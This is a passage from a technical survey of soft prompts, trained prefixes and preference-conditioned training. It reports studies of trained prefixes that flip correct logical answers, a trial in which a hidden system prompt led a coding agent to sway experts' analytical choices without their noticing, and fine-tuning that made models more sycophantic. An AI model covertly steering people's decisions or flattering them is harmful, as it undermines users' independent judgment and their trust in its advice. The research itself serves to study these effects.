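$$d = \log\frac{p(A \mid q, P_1)}{p(B \mid q, P_1)} - \log\frac{p(A \mid q, P_2)}{p(B \mid q, P_2)} .$$

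Suppose a model chooses a risky option with probability 62% for a person with high risk tolerance and 38% for a cautious one. The log odds are about 0.5 and −0.5, so the effect, which is the difference between them, is about 1.

One study measured the effects of 57 persona attributes in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, each pair consisting of a model before and after further training. It compared two ways of predicting how training changes these effects: multiplying them all by the same number, or using a separate multiplier for each attribute and type of question. Separate multipliers predicted answers to 45 new questions better in six of the seven pairs, but the improvement was statistically solid only for OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. For OLMo-3, they lowered the typical error by about 4%. Training strengthened most persona effects in that model but weakened the effect of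 gender on all three types of question.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether gains learned with some prompts still worked when the prompts changed. After rewording, newly fitted gains beat the old ones in all six pairs tested, even when the old ones could be rescaled by a common factor. In three of these pairs, the rescaled old gains did worse than a single multiplier for everything. Changing only the worked examples did less harm, and the old gains were still useful in four of six pairs. They also compared prompts directly within each trained model, without using the earlier version, and newly fitted gains again did better after rewording in all six.

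A rephrased persona may keep much of its overall effect while the pattern of effects changes, so that age matters more and income less, for instance. Comparing the old and new fitted gains can hide this change. Their correlations were 0.97 to 0.99 when the calculation included their shared average level, but only 0.15 to 0.63 after subtracting it. Anyone who relies on a particular pattern needs to measure it again with the new wording.

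A model can respond strongly to a persona without responding accurately. When Zhou and colleagues compared models with human survey data, choosing the version that responded more strongly could worsen the match. Adjusting the overall sharpness of the model's answers removed most of this loss, but errors in how it ordered social groups remained.

### Trained prefixes that reverse logical answers

Trained vectors can override a model's answer even when it would otherwise be correct. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* tests this with syllogisms, whose correct answers a program can compute. For example, "All ravens are birds" and "All birds are animals" imply that all ravens are animals. The models had to say whether a conclusion followed (valid or invalid) or whether a set of statements could all be true together (satisfiable or unsatisfiable).

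The study trained soft prompts to change the model's answers from "valid" to "invalid" and from "unsatisfiable" to "satisfiable". Adding premises can't make a valid inference invalid or a contradictory set of statements satisfiable, so a successful prefix must have changed the model's judgment rather than supplied a legitimate reason for a different answer.

Its 256 logical forms each came in four styles of wording, from meaningful words to random strings. Half the forms were for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing. If $S$ is the set of training examples to flip, $A$ is all the training examples that the model originally answered correctly, and $y_t$ is the target answer, the main training loss was

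$$-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\log p(y_t \mid P, x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A}\log p(y_{\text{correct}} \mid P, x).$$

The first term rewards the wrong answer on the targeted examples, and the second rewards correct answers on all of them. The table gives results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on unseen logical forms. The flip rate is the share of targeted answers that changed, and damage is the share of correct answers in the other class that became wrong.

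| Change | Test | Flip rate | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | Wording style used in training | 85.4% | 0.5% |
| Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | Random strings | 90.3% | 1.8% |
| Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | Rephrased prompt | 75.8% | 1.6% |
| Valid to invalid | Wording style used in training | 89.6% | 0.0% |
| Valid to invalid | Random strings | 73.6% | 0.1% |
| Valid to invalid | Rephrased prompt | 72.0% | 0.1% |

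With new wordings and rephrased prompts, flip rates were 53% to 72% for Qwen3-8B and 40% to 56% for Gemma 4 31B. Random vectors of the same size had much weaker effects. On Gemma's validity judgments, for example, they flipped fewer than 1% of answers, while trained ones flipped 54% to 56%. Each result in the table rests on only six logical forms, but the study repeated the comparison on four different splits. In Qwen3.6 and Gemma, trained prefixes beat random ones in all 16 comparisons, by 37 to 99 percentage points.

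The low damage is not evidence that the prefixes are precise. About 91% of the test forms already had the target answer, so a model that always output "invalid" would score a 100% flip rate and no damage. With the prefixes, Qwen3.6 gave the target answer in 96% to 99% of the cases it had originally answered correctly, close to the 100% that such a model would give. The second term of the loss does little to discourage a bias toward the target answer, because it also rewards that answer on every example outside the targeted class.

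When the study randomly swapped which of A and B stood for "invalid", the model's preference followed the meaning rather than the letter. But the prefixes' effect did not transfer reliably between the two kinds of judgment, whereas a general logical operation would. The study concludes that the main effect is a broad preference for one answer within a task.

The simplest form of such a preference would add a fixed amount $b$ to the target answer's lead over the original answer:

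$$M_P(x) = M_0(x) + b .$$

If $b = 3$, an answer with a lead of −1 flips, because its new lead is 2, while one with a lead of −4 does not. The study fitted simple models of this general kind, which predict the new lead from the old one and the type of answer. These fits approximated Gemma's leads much better than those of the two Qwen models. For Qwen, they often predicted which answers would flip but generally not how much each lead would change. A simple shift therefore explains many of the flips, and the rest depend on something that varies from example to example.

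We would expect a broad bias if the prefix mostly added the same vector to every input, as Petrov and colleagues found for trained prefixes within an attention layer. The bias doesn't prove this mechanism, though, because the models have many layers and a broad bias was an easy way to lower the loss.

### Why trained prefixes are hard to read

These prefixes had to be judged by their effects because their vectors can't be read as an instruction. In 2021, Khashabi and colleagues showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that reading a soft prompt by replacing each vector with the closest word in the vocabulary can be badly misleading. They trained soft prompts that performed a task within 2% of the best prompt of the same length, while the nearest words formed an arbitrary text the researchers had chosen. That text could even describe a contradictory task.

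This is possible because many vectors share the same nearest word, and training can find ones that suit the task. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* likewise calls the nearest-word method "at best a rough diagnostic". The study also tested short, irrelevant phrases before the syllogisms. Some changed individual answers, but none reproduced the trained prefixes' effect on new forms and wordings.

A prefix restricted to ordinary tokens can still be unreadable. Akar's search selects tokens for the activations they produce, so the string is normally gibberish. Akar therefore has another model rewrite it as fluent text partway through the search, which then continues from the rewritten version. Even a fluent prefix needs testing, because the search scores it on its effect on activations, not the accuracy of its description.

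### A lean set by a system prompt

A system prompt can also steer people through the advice a model gives them. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial with 50 specialists in causal inference. Each specialist used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to estimate the benefit of an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to extend or end the programme. Anthropic's summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), presents the trial as a check on the usual assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter.

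*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an analysis involving four choices, each with two defensible options: whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two statistical comparisons to use, whether to assess all members' farms or only enrolled ones, and whether to weight farms equally or by production. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The participants did not know this.

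KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade-press article, adds that the lean came from a hidden system prompt given to Claude Opus 4.8. The prompt told the agent to argue for its assigned option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The researchers preregistered their analysis plan, but only after 17 participants had started.

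On the four analytical choices, participants went with the agent's lean 86% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if the lean had no effect. Reversing the lean changed the probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points. On the final recommendation, the effect was only 17 points and not statistically significant ($p = 0.069$). But in an analysis that Herdağdelen and colleagues describe as exploratory, the four earlier leans predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

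The 86% reflects both the prompt's effect on the agent and the agent's effect on people. But the prompt could affect participants only through the agent, so the 72-point effect means that reversing the prompt must have changed the agent's behaviour in at least 72% of decisions. Without an assigned lean, an agent chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, according to KIberblick. Coin flips set the leans, so the prompt must often have made the agent argue against its usual choice.

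Participants rarely credited this influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. On 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a side. Participants knew the statistical methods but not the subject area, and the data were synthetic. In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) also points out that the task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are easier to influence on matters they care less about.

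Prompts that state an attitude can have much less effect than prompts that name an option. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave two coding agents a social-science question that many human teams had already analysed, with and without a stated anti-immigration belief in the prompt. For both agents, the average estimate moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, while the human researchers' estimates had shifted towards their own views. The stated belief changed some of the agents' analytical decisions, but the changes in one agent were unrelated to those in the other ($r = -0.03$ across 193 decisions). Unlike Claude, whose prompt had said which option to argue for, these agents would have had to work out which analytical choices favoured the stated belief.

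## One frozen model with a separate prefix for each task or user

A server can keep one frozen model in memory and attach a different trained prefix to each request. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Don't Start Over* as a "1+N" system, with one general model and thousands or even millions of soft prompts, each for a single user. The main obstacles are usually learning a good prefix from one person's data, combining prefixes, and choosing the right one for a request with no task label, rather than storage or computation.

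### How different prefixes share a batch

Servers process requests in batches because reading the model's weights from memory is slow, and one read can serve every request in the batch. In each layer, the server stacks the vectors from all the requests and multiplies them by the same matrices. It handles the requests separately only in attention, where each request's tokens attend to that request's own key-value cache. A trained prefix is the first few entries in this cache, so the server can process requests with different prefixes in the same batch.

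LoRA changes the matrices themselves. A request from user $u$ needs

$$(W + B_u A_u)\,x = Wx + B_u (A_u x),$$

so the server can compute $Wx$ for the whole batch at once but has to apply the small matrices user by user. In 2021, Li and Liang wrote that other lightweight methods could not process several users in one batch, which is no longer true. Qualcomm's *LoRAX Support with vLLM* describes a server on which each request can name a different LoRA, and vLLM, a widely used open-source server, documents the same feature.

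The remaining limits concern how many LoRAs fit in memory. NVIDIA lists settings for the maximum rank and the number of LoRAs loaded at once. Ray's *Multi-LoRA deployment* keeps a limited number on each copy of the server (16 in its example) and discards the least recently used one to make room. With 10,000 occasional users, most requests would wait for a LoRA to load.

Prefixes are simpler to batch than LoRA adapters in principle, but the ready-made batching feature is for LoRA. Users can send a soft prompt to vLLM as embeddings instead of text. In the forum thread *Prompt_embeds usage in vllm openai completion api*, a user tried this with a small model and got replies unrelated to those the same embeddings produced locally, though the user's own code may have been the cause.

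### Storage for 10,000 users

The ten-position prefix for GPT-2 Medium contains 491,520 numbers. At two bytes each, prefixes for 10,000 users take up

$$10{,}000 \times 491{,}520 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 9.8 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

The table compares this with the alternatives and repeats the calculation for Qwen3-8B. The LoRA has rank 8 and applies to the query and value matrices in every layer.

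| Stored for 10,000 users | GPT-2 Medium | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompts, 10 vectors | 0.2 GB | 0.8 GB |
| Per-layer prefixes, 10 positions | 9.8 GB | 14.7 GB |
| LoRAs, rank 8 | 15.7 GB | 76.7 GB |
| Full copies of the model | 6,900 GB | 164,000 GB |

In GPT-2 Medium, a LoRA of rank 5 would be the same size as the prefix. The size gap between LoRA and prefix is wider in Qwen3-8B because every four query heads share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the prefix more than the LoRA. All 10,000 prefixes together take less space than one copy of Qwen3-8B.

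A soft prompt takes up less disk space than a per-layer prefix of the same length, but it takes up as much memory when in use, because the model turns it into keys and values at every layer.

A ten-position prefix in front of a 1,000-token conversation adds about 1% to the attention computation and uses ten places in the context window. Longer prefixes require more computation and memory. In *Latent Personal Memory* (Das, Amballa and colleagues, 2026), a soft prompt of 450 vectors per user raised Qwen3-8B's average cache from 57 to 120 megabytes. An unmerged LoRA takes up no positions. A written instruction that all users share also has an advantage over separate prefixes, since the server can compute its keys and values once and reuse them for everyone.

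### Prefixes for sentiment and topic

Much of the early work on storing several prefixes for one model concerned attributes of text, such as positive or negative sentiment. In 2022, Qian and colleagues trained the prefixes for opposed attributes together instead of one at a time. Their method, known as contrastive prefixes, adds a term to the usual loss. For a training text $x$ with attribute $y$, and with all attributes equally common, it is

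$$-\log \frac{p(x \mid P_y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid P_{y'})} .$$

If a positive review is three times as probable with the positive prefix as with the negative one, this term is $-\log 0.75$, or about 0.29, and it approaches zero as the ratio grows. The usual loss falls when a prefix captures anything that makes the training texts more likely, including their subject matter, but the extra term falls only when the prefixes capture what distinguishes the two attributes.

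The extra term doesn't remove the subject matter completely. *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (2023) shows several systems continuing the words "The last time". GPT-2 without a prefix wrote about the Dow and a US regulator. It wrote about seeing a film when given either an ordinary or a contrastive prefix, probably because the training texts were film reviews.

*LiFi* (Shi, Cai and Yang, 2024) describes prefix methods as efficient but weak at controlling text. In its tests on GPT-2, DisCup, which trains a prefix with help from a classifier, turned neutral openings into positive text 84% of the time. Two methods that adjust the model's token probabilities as it generates text reached 91% and 95%, and the paper's own adapters reached 99%.

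Prefixes did better in a more recent comparison. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) ran twelve published systems on the same four datasets and averaged the results of three classifiers. DisCup produced the requested sentiment 91.5% of the time. Prior CTG, which learns its prefixes for GPT-2 Medium, reached 92.6% on sentiment and 84.3% on topic. Llama 2 70B, which is about 200 times larger than GPT-2 Medium, reached 90.7% and 55.6% with a written instruction.

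The topic result may overstate how well the prefixes work, because the classifiers learned their four categories from AG News, a news dataset that researchers also commonly use to train topic prefixes. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show whether a trained prefix would still beat an instruction given to a current model.

### Joining prefixes

The simplest way to ask for two attributes is to place one prefix after the other. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which this gave some control over both, but the softmax makes the prefixes compete for attention. If each prefix, used alone, takes 40% of a token's attention and leaves 60% for the input, then with both present and all scores unchanged, each prefix gets 29% and the input 43%. Both prefixes and the input therefore have less influence than in training. Separately trained cartridges fail for similar reasons when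 a server loads many of them together.

Some attributes also rarely occur together in the training texts. When *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2022) combined positive sentiment with the topic of business, the score for contrastive prefixes fell to 41.7. The paper's own method, which searches for a prefix in the region where the training examples of the two attributes overlap, scored 91.7.

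Lorandi and Belz counted a text as correct only if both its sentiment and its topic were right. Prior CTG, which combines attributes in a learned space instead of joining prefixes end to end, succeeded on 54% of texts, and Llama 2 with an instruction succeeded on 48%. Prior CTG got the sentiment right in 86% of texts and the topic in 65%. If these were independent, both would be right in 56% of texts, so most of the loss came from weaker control of each attribute. Another system, which merges attribute vectors into one prefix, scored 12.5%, the same as choosing randomly among the eight combinations, so the requested attributes probably had no effect in that run.

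### Learning a vector for each user

A person's preferences are harder to label than sentiment. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, learn them from pairs of replies in which the user preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$. Each user $u$ has a soft prompt $e_u = e_0 + o_u$, where $e_0$ is common to everyone and $o_u$ is personal. The loss extends direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred reply more strongly than the original model $\pi_0$ did:

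$$\ell(e) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x, e)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x, e)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\ell(e_u) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(e_0) .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ limits how far the model moves from the original. The term with $e_0$ trains a general-purpose prompt for people who have given no feedback.

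For large groups, Li and colleagues also tried building each user's prompt as a weighted mixture of $K$ shared prompts, so that each user needs only $K$ numbers. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) similarly trains a single shared soft prompt for a frozen model and gives each user one number per vector. That number can lengthen, shorten or reverse the vector, but can't otherwise change its direction. Both methods weaken the privacy advantage that Li and Liang saw in separate prefixes, because everyone's data shapes the shared prompts.

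Li and Zhou's group trained a rank-8 LoRA along with the user vectors instead of keeping the model frozen, so their results show what a model can do after learning to respond to such vectors.

One test simulated conflicting tastes by having seven annotators always prefer the longer of two summaries and three always prefer the shorter. With user vectors, the model's preferences matched the annotators' in 91% of comparisons, against 59% after ordinary preference training. For the three who preferred short summaries, the figures were 94% and 25%. The model also learned to give those three annotators empty summaries, which few real users would want. The training data contained no empty summaries, but an empty summary is the extreme case of "shorter is better".

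The vectors came from about 2,300 comparisons per person, far more than most users would provide. For new users, the model used the general prompt and was no more accurate than with ordinary training (55.3% versus 55.4%).

### Trained vectors against written profiles

A written profile needs no training, so a user vector is worth training only if it works better. Li and colleagues compared the two using six simulated users, each with one simple preference, such as for concise or unfriendly replies. GPT-4, as judge, chose the replies from the model with user vectors 70% of the time over those from the original model with the user's true preference stated in its prompt. The comparison favours the vectors because only the model that used them had received preference training. It would have been fairer to test the written preference on a model that had also received this training.

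In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the method on real people. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on ratings that participants had given two years earlier for the PRISM dataset, with a soft prompt of ten vectors for each person. Then 530 of those people returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which. The table shows how often each model gave the preferred first reply and how participants rated the whole conversation out of 100, relative to the original model.

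| Model | Preferred first reply | Rating against original |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with a vector per user | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | – |
| Original type, with a written profile | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The user vectors easily beat written profiles averaging 175 or 581 tokens. But most of the gain came from fine-tuning, which the model without user vectors also had. The vectors themselves added only about 1.5 points to the rating.

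The written profiles did poorly partly because they led to shorter replies. First replies averaged 262 characters with a written profile, 306 from the original model and 355 from the fine-tuned ones, and an extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of a reply being chosen by 1.57. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the written profile was no longer significantly worse than no profile on choices and rankings, while the user vectors still did better than the original model. Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic, which participants rewarded.

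The study also casts doubt on tests with simulated users. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the same conversations. It picked the participant's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. By comparison, the participants' own ratings agreed with their rankings 69% of the time. An AI judge may therefore be good enough to compare methods on average but still be a poor guide to whether a reply suits a particular person.

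### New users on a frozen model

*Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, 2026) keeps the model frozen and focuses on people absent from training. It represents each person by a vector of 128 numbers, which a shared network turns into 24 soft-prompt vectors for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Training adjusts the person's vector and the network so that the model predicts that person's posts. An additional loss term trains each person's vector to predict those posts better than someone else's vector does, much as contrastive prefixes are trained for sentiment.

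For a new person, an encoder estimates the 128 numbers from the person's 8 to 64 posts. Sixty steps of gradient descent then refine the estimate while everything else stays fixed. This takes about 30 seconds. At two bytes per number, the result occupies 256 bytes, so 10,000 people require 2.6 megabytes in addition to the shared network.

Cho and Cheong then asked the model questions and had a classifier, trained on human writing, predict from the answers the person's type on the four axes of the MBTI, a popular personality questionnaire. The table gives results for 120 new people as AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks someone with a trait above someone without it (0.5 for random guessing).

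| How the model learned about the person | Everyday questions | Interview questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained vector, refined | 0.754 | 0.782 |
| Trained vector, encoder only | 0.649 | 0.729 |
| Predicted traits stated in the prompt | 0.651 | 0.655 |
| Written summary of ten posts | 0.620 | 0.578 |
| Five posts in the prompt | 0.592 | 0.656 |
| Another person's vector | 0.499 | 0.468 |

The last row is a control, which shows that the effect comes from having the right person's vector and not from conditioning in general. But the result is narrow, because on two datasets that use the Big Five, a better-established set of traits, every method did poorly and none consistently beat the others. Cho and Cheong also warn that the classifier may respond partly to topic or vocabulary.

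The refinement step appears to matter most. On everyday questions, the encoder's estimate did no better than stating the person's traits in words. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) similarly reports that prompt-based learning on earlier users did not improve a frozen model's results for new ones. Both results suggest that a user's own data has to shape the prefix directly.

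Methods outside the prefix family may need less data. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) models each user's preferences as a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions and estimates the weights from ten responses. In a human evaluation, the personalized replies beat GPT-4o's default replies 67% of the time.

### When the underlying model changes

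Trained prefixes work only with the model they were trained for, because another model has different embeddings and attention matrices. A LoRA has the same drawback, while a written profile can be used with a new model unchanged. Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid retraining every prefix by training one network to convert old soft prompts into new ones. They moved about 30,000 users' prompts, trained to predict film and television ratings, from a Llama model with 1 billion weights to one with 3 billion.

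The typical error was 0.91 stars with converted prompts, 0.94 with prompts retrained from scratch and 1.24 with random ones. Training the converter on only 2,000 users took about half an hour, compared with 24 hours for full retraining. But the converter has 88 million parameters and learned from rating data, so it may have improved the predictions without carrying over much information about individual users. Giving the converter prompts from the wrong users would have tested this.

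Cho and Cheong ran that control when they moved their personality vectors to Llama 3.1 8B with a new shared network. The AUC was 0.592 with the right person's vector and 0.492 with someone else's. The vectors still carried some personal information after the move, but the AUC with the right person's vector was well below the scores on the original model.

### Choosing the prefix for a request

A server can use a login to choose which user's prefix to load, but which part of that user's history matters depends on the question. Das and colleagues therefore generate a different prefix for each question. Their method stores about 65,000 numbers per user in a set of slots. A shared network uses the question to attend to these slots and produces a short soft prompt. The language model, from the Qwen3 family, stays frozen.

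On PersonaMem, a multiple-choice test about the histories of 20 users, this method scored 48.2% with Qwen3-8B. A fixed soft prompt of 450 vectors scored 31.2%, a separate LoRA for each user scored 44.3%, and searching for relevant passages and adding them to the prompt scored 44.5%. Putting the full history in the prompt scored 53.3% but needed 64 times as much cache.

Compressed memories were much worse at facts. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about details of long conversations, accuracy was 33% with the question-dependent prefix, about the same as with LoRA, compared with 51% with text search and 71% with the full conversation. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) combines the two approaches, using a fixed prefix for each user's lasting preferences and another computed from the records most relevant to the question. It also trains a shared LoRA, so the model is not strictly frozen.

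If nobody announces the task at all, the server has to infer it. Zhao and colleagues mention a 2024 dialogue system that selects among stored soft prompts, as well as 2022 methods that retrieve or blend prompts from similar tasks as a starting point for training on a new one. The model can also do the choosing itself. If prefix $P_k$ is suitable for a share $p(k)$ of requests, then by Bayes' rule the probability that message $x$ needs it is

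$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{p(k)\,p(x \mid P_k)}{\sum_j p(j)\,p(x \mid P_j)} .$$

If two tasks are equally common and a message is nine times as probable with the first task's prefix as with the second's, the message belongs to the first task with probability 0.9. Computing these probabilities takes one run over the message for each stored prefix, which is practical for five tasks but not for thousands of users. The method also works only if the prefixes were trained to predict the user's side of the conversation. Li and Liang's loss covers only the reply, so message probabilities computed with their prefixes might be a poor guide to the task.

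If it is unclear which of two tasks a request belongs to, a server could blend their prefixes, but the blend may suit neither task, just as a run of equal heads and tails matches neither of two biased coins. Wenliang and colleagues suggest combining several copies of the model, each with its own prompt, which avoids this problem but requires an extra run for each prefix.

Properly replacing the wrong prefix partway through a conversation also means processing the whole conversation again, because the stored keys and values of the user's earlier messages depend on the prefix that was in place when the model read them. A developer who uses written instructions can instead add a new one at the end.

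## One model trained to follow many preference settings

Users often differ in the relative importance they give to a few known qualities, such as helpfulness, safety and humour. A developer can then train one model to respond to a prefix that states the balance, and users can change the balance later by changing the prefix. This training changes the model's weights. Separate soft prompts for each user leave the model frozen, and they make sense when people differ in ways that are hard to list in advance.

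### Rewards and trade-offs

To balance qualities, training needs a score for each. A reward model is a network that reads a question $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. It learns from pairs of replies in which people preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write replies that score well. The usual objective also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it was before this stage:

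$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$, the policy, is the model's probability distribution over replies. The best possible policy multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. If $\beta = 0.5$ and two replies were originally equally likely, one that scores a point higher becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the other.

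The standard way to handle several objectives, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, describe it, is to replace $r$ with a weighted sum $\sum_k w_k r_k$ whose weights add up to one. The list of weights is the preference setting. Suppose a risky question has three possible replies:

| Reply | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | −1 |
| Answer with warnings | 1 | 1 |
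| Full answer | −1 | 2 |

No reply beats another on both objectives, so all three lie on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where improving one objective means worsening another. With a harmlessness weight of 0.8, the refusal scores highest (1.4). With equal weights, the answer with warnings scores highest, and with a harmlessness weight of 0.2, the full answer does. The refusal scores highest once the weight passes two thirds. If the harmlessness model gave scores twice as large, that threshold would fall to one half. The meaning of a request for 80% harmlessness therefore depends on the reward models used in training.

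### Writing the setting into the prompt

Rewards-in-Context, a 2024 method, scores existing replies with each reward model, writes the scores into the prompt, and fine-tunes the model to produce the reply that received them. A second stage trains the model on the best of its own replies, generated under randomly chosen preference settings. When a user later specifies how much weight to give each reward, the system converts the weights into target scores and puts those in the prompt. The method requires the range of each reward in advance, and it trains the model to imitate scored replies instead of directly maximising the reward.

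More recent methods put the reward weights in the prompt and train the model with reinforcement learning. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents multi-objective control (MOC), which places a marker for each reward, followed by its weight, before the user's question. Training draws from eleven pairs of weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. It uses PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes replies more likely when they score better than expected, while limiting the size of each update.

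MOC has two goals. If $p$ is the list of weights, $J_k$ the training objective for reward $k$, and $R$ the list of rewards, the goals are to maximise

$$\sum_k p_k J_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\max\big(0,\; \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbb{E}[R],\, p) - \phi\big).$$

The first goal is the usual weighted sum of the rewards. The second penalises the model when its average rewards are too far from the weights, measured by mean squared error with a tolerance $\phi$ of 0.1. At each update, the algorithm sets how much each goal counts so that the step should improve both where possible. It does this with an approximation that avoids a separate backward pass for each reward, which let the researchers train a 7-billion-parameter model on a single A6000 graphics card.

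The second goal makes replies differ more between settings, partly by making them worse on qualities with low weights, which a user might not expect. MOC rescales each reward so that the running average becomes 1 and each standard deviation counts for 0.5. A weight of 0.5 therefore sets the target one standard deviation below average, and a weight of 0 sets it two below. For example, if a user gives humour a weight of 0, MOC trains the model to avoid funny replies, even though the user may not mind them.

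The penalty makes the model follow the setting much more reliably. He and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the outcomes come in exactly the order of the requested weights and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. With a Qwen2.5 model, tau was 0.96 for the full method, 0.56 without the penalty, and 0.02 with only the penalty. Tau measures only order, so a model could score 1 even if its replies barely changed from one setting to the next.

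### Measuring a whole curve

Researchers often compare entire trade-off curves by hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that at least one of a method's settings beats on every objective. For two outcomes that score (1, 3) and (3, 1), measured from (0, 0), this region has an area of 5. Adding an outcome at (2, 2) increases it to 6. A method's hypervolume can therefore rise because its replies improve, because they cover a wider range of trade-offs, or only because more settings were tested.

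On questions from an assistant dataset, MOC with Llama 2 7B reached a hypervolume of 14.2 for humour and helpfulness, compared with 6.7 for Rewards-in-Context. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MOC reached 10.2 and Rewards-in-Context reached 9.3. MOC had a tau of 1.00 on both pairs, while Rewards-in-Context had 0.78 on the first and 0.91 on the second.

Control was weaker with three objectives. Across eleven preference settings for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, MOC's tau averaged 0.66, compared with 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context. MOC's tau was lowest for helpfulness, at 0.51.

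Responses can also contain poor advice that these scores don't reflect. In a run where safety was not one of the objectives, someone asked the MOC model how to get close to a crocodile without it snapping. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model's answer was to approach slowly or distract the animal with food, and with all the weight on humour, it was to wear a really big hat.

### Choosing which settings to train on

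Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, state the weights in plain English. Each prompt starts with a prefix such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective and then the user's question. Their method, MAESTRO, trains the model with PPO on the weighted reward alone, without a penalty like MOC's. Asked "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?", the trained model lists game animals when all the weight is on helpfulness. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and advises checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses.

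Lee and colleagues are mainly concerned with how often training should use each setting. Earlier methods drew the weights from a fixed distribution, often a Dirichlet, whose parameters control whether the draws fall mostly near even splits or near the extremes. Lee and colleagues tried three fixed versions, and none worked well for both harmlessness with helpfulness and humour with helpfulness. The version that favoured even splits was the best of the three for the first pair but the worst for the second, where the trade-off curve collapsed.

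MAESTRO adjusts the distribution during training, starting with all settings equally likely. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw eight settings from the current distribution and have the model answer a question under each.
2. Score each reply by roughly how it ranks in the batch on each objective, then combine the ranks using the requested weights. Ranking prevents a reward with large numbers from dominating.
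3. Shift the distribution towards settings where the model did worse than average.
4. Draw 64 settings from the new distribution and train the model on them with PPO.

For step 3, let $\alpha_i$ be the Dirichlet parameter for objective $i$, $S$ the sum of these parameters, $R_j$ the score of reply $j$, $b$ the average score, $w_{ij}$ the weight on objective $i$ in setting $j$, and $\psi$ the digamma function, so that $\psi(\alpha_i) - \psi(S)$ is the expected value of $\log w_{ij}$. The update is

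$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta \hat g_i}, \qquad \hat g_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} (R_j - b)\big(\log w_{ij} - \psi(\alpha_i) + \psi(S)\big).$$

If replies score well when objective $i$ has a high weight, $\hat g_i$ is positive and $\alpha_i$ shrinks, so later rounds give that objective less weight. Eight replies give a noisy estimate, but the step size $\eta$ is small (0.1 for two objectives), so no single round moves the distribution far.

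The table gives results for Llama 2 7B on BeaverTails, a dataset that contains many harmful questions. "Worst" is each method's lowest weighted reward across the settings. Rewarded Soups trains one model per objective and averages the models' weights to suit the setting. Bone Soups refines this method. Panacea trains a single model but puts the setting into the LoRA matrices instead of the prompt.

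| Method | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Worst | Hypervolume, humour–helpful | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 |

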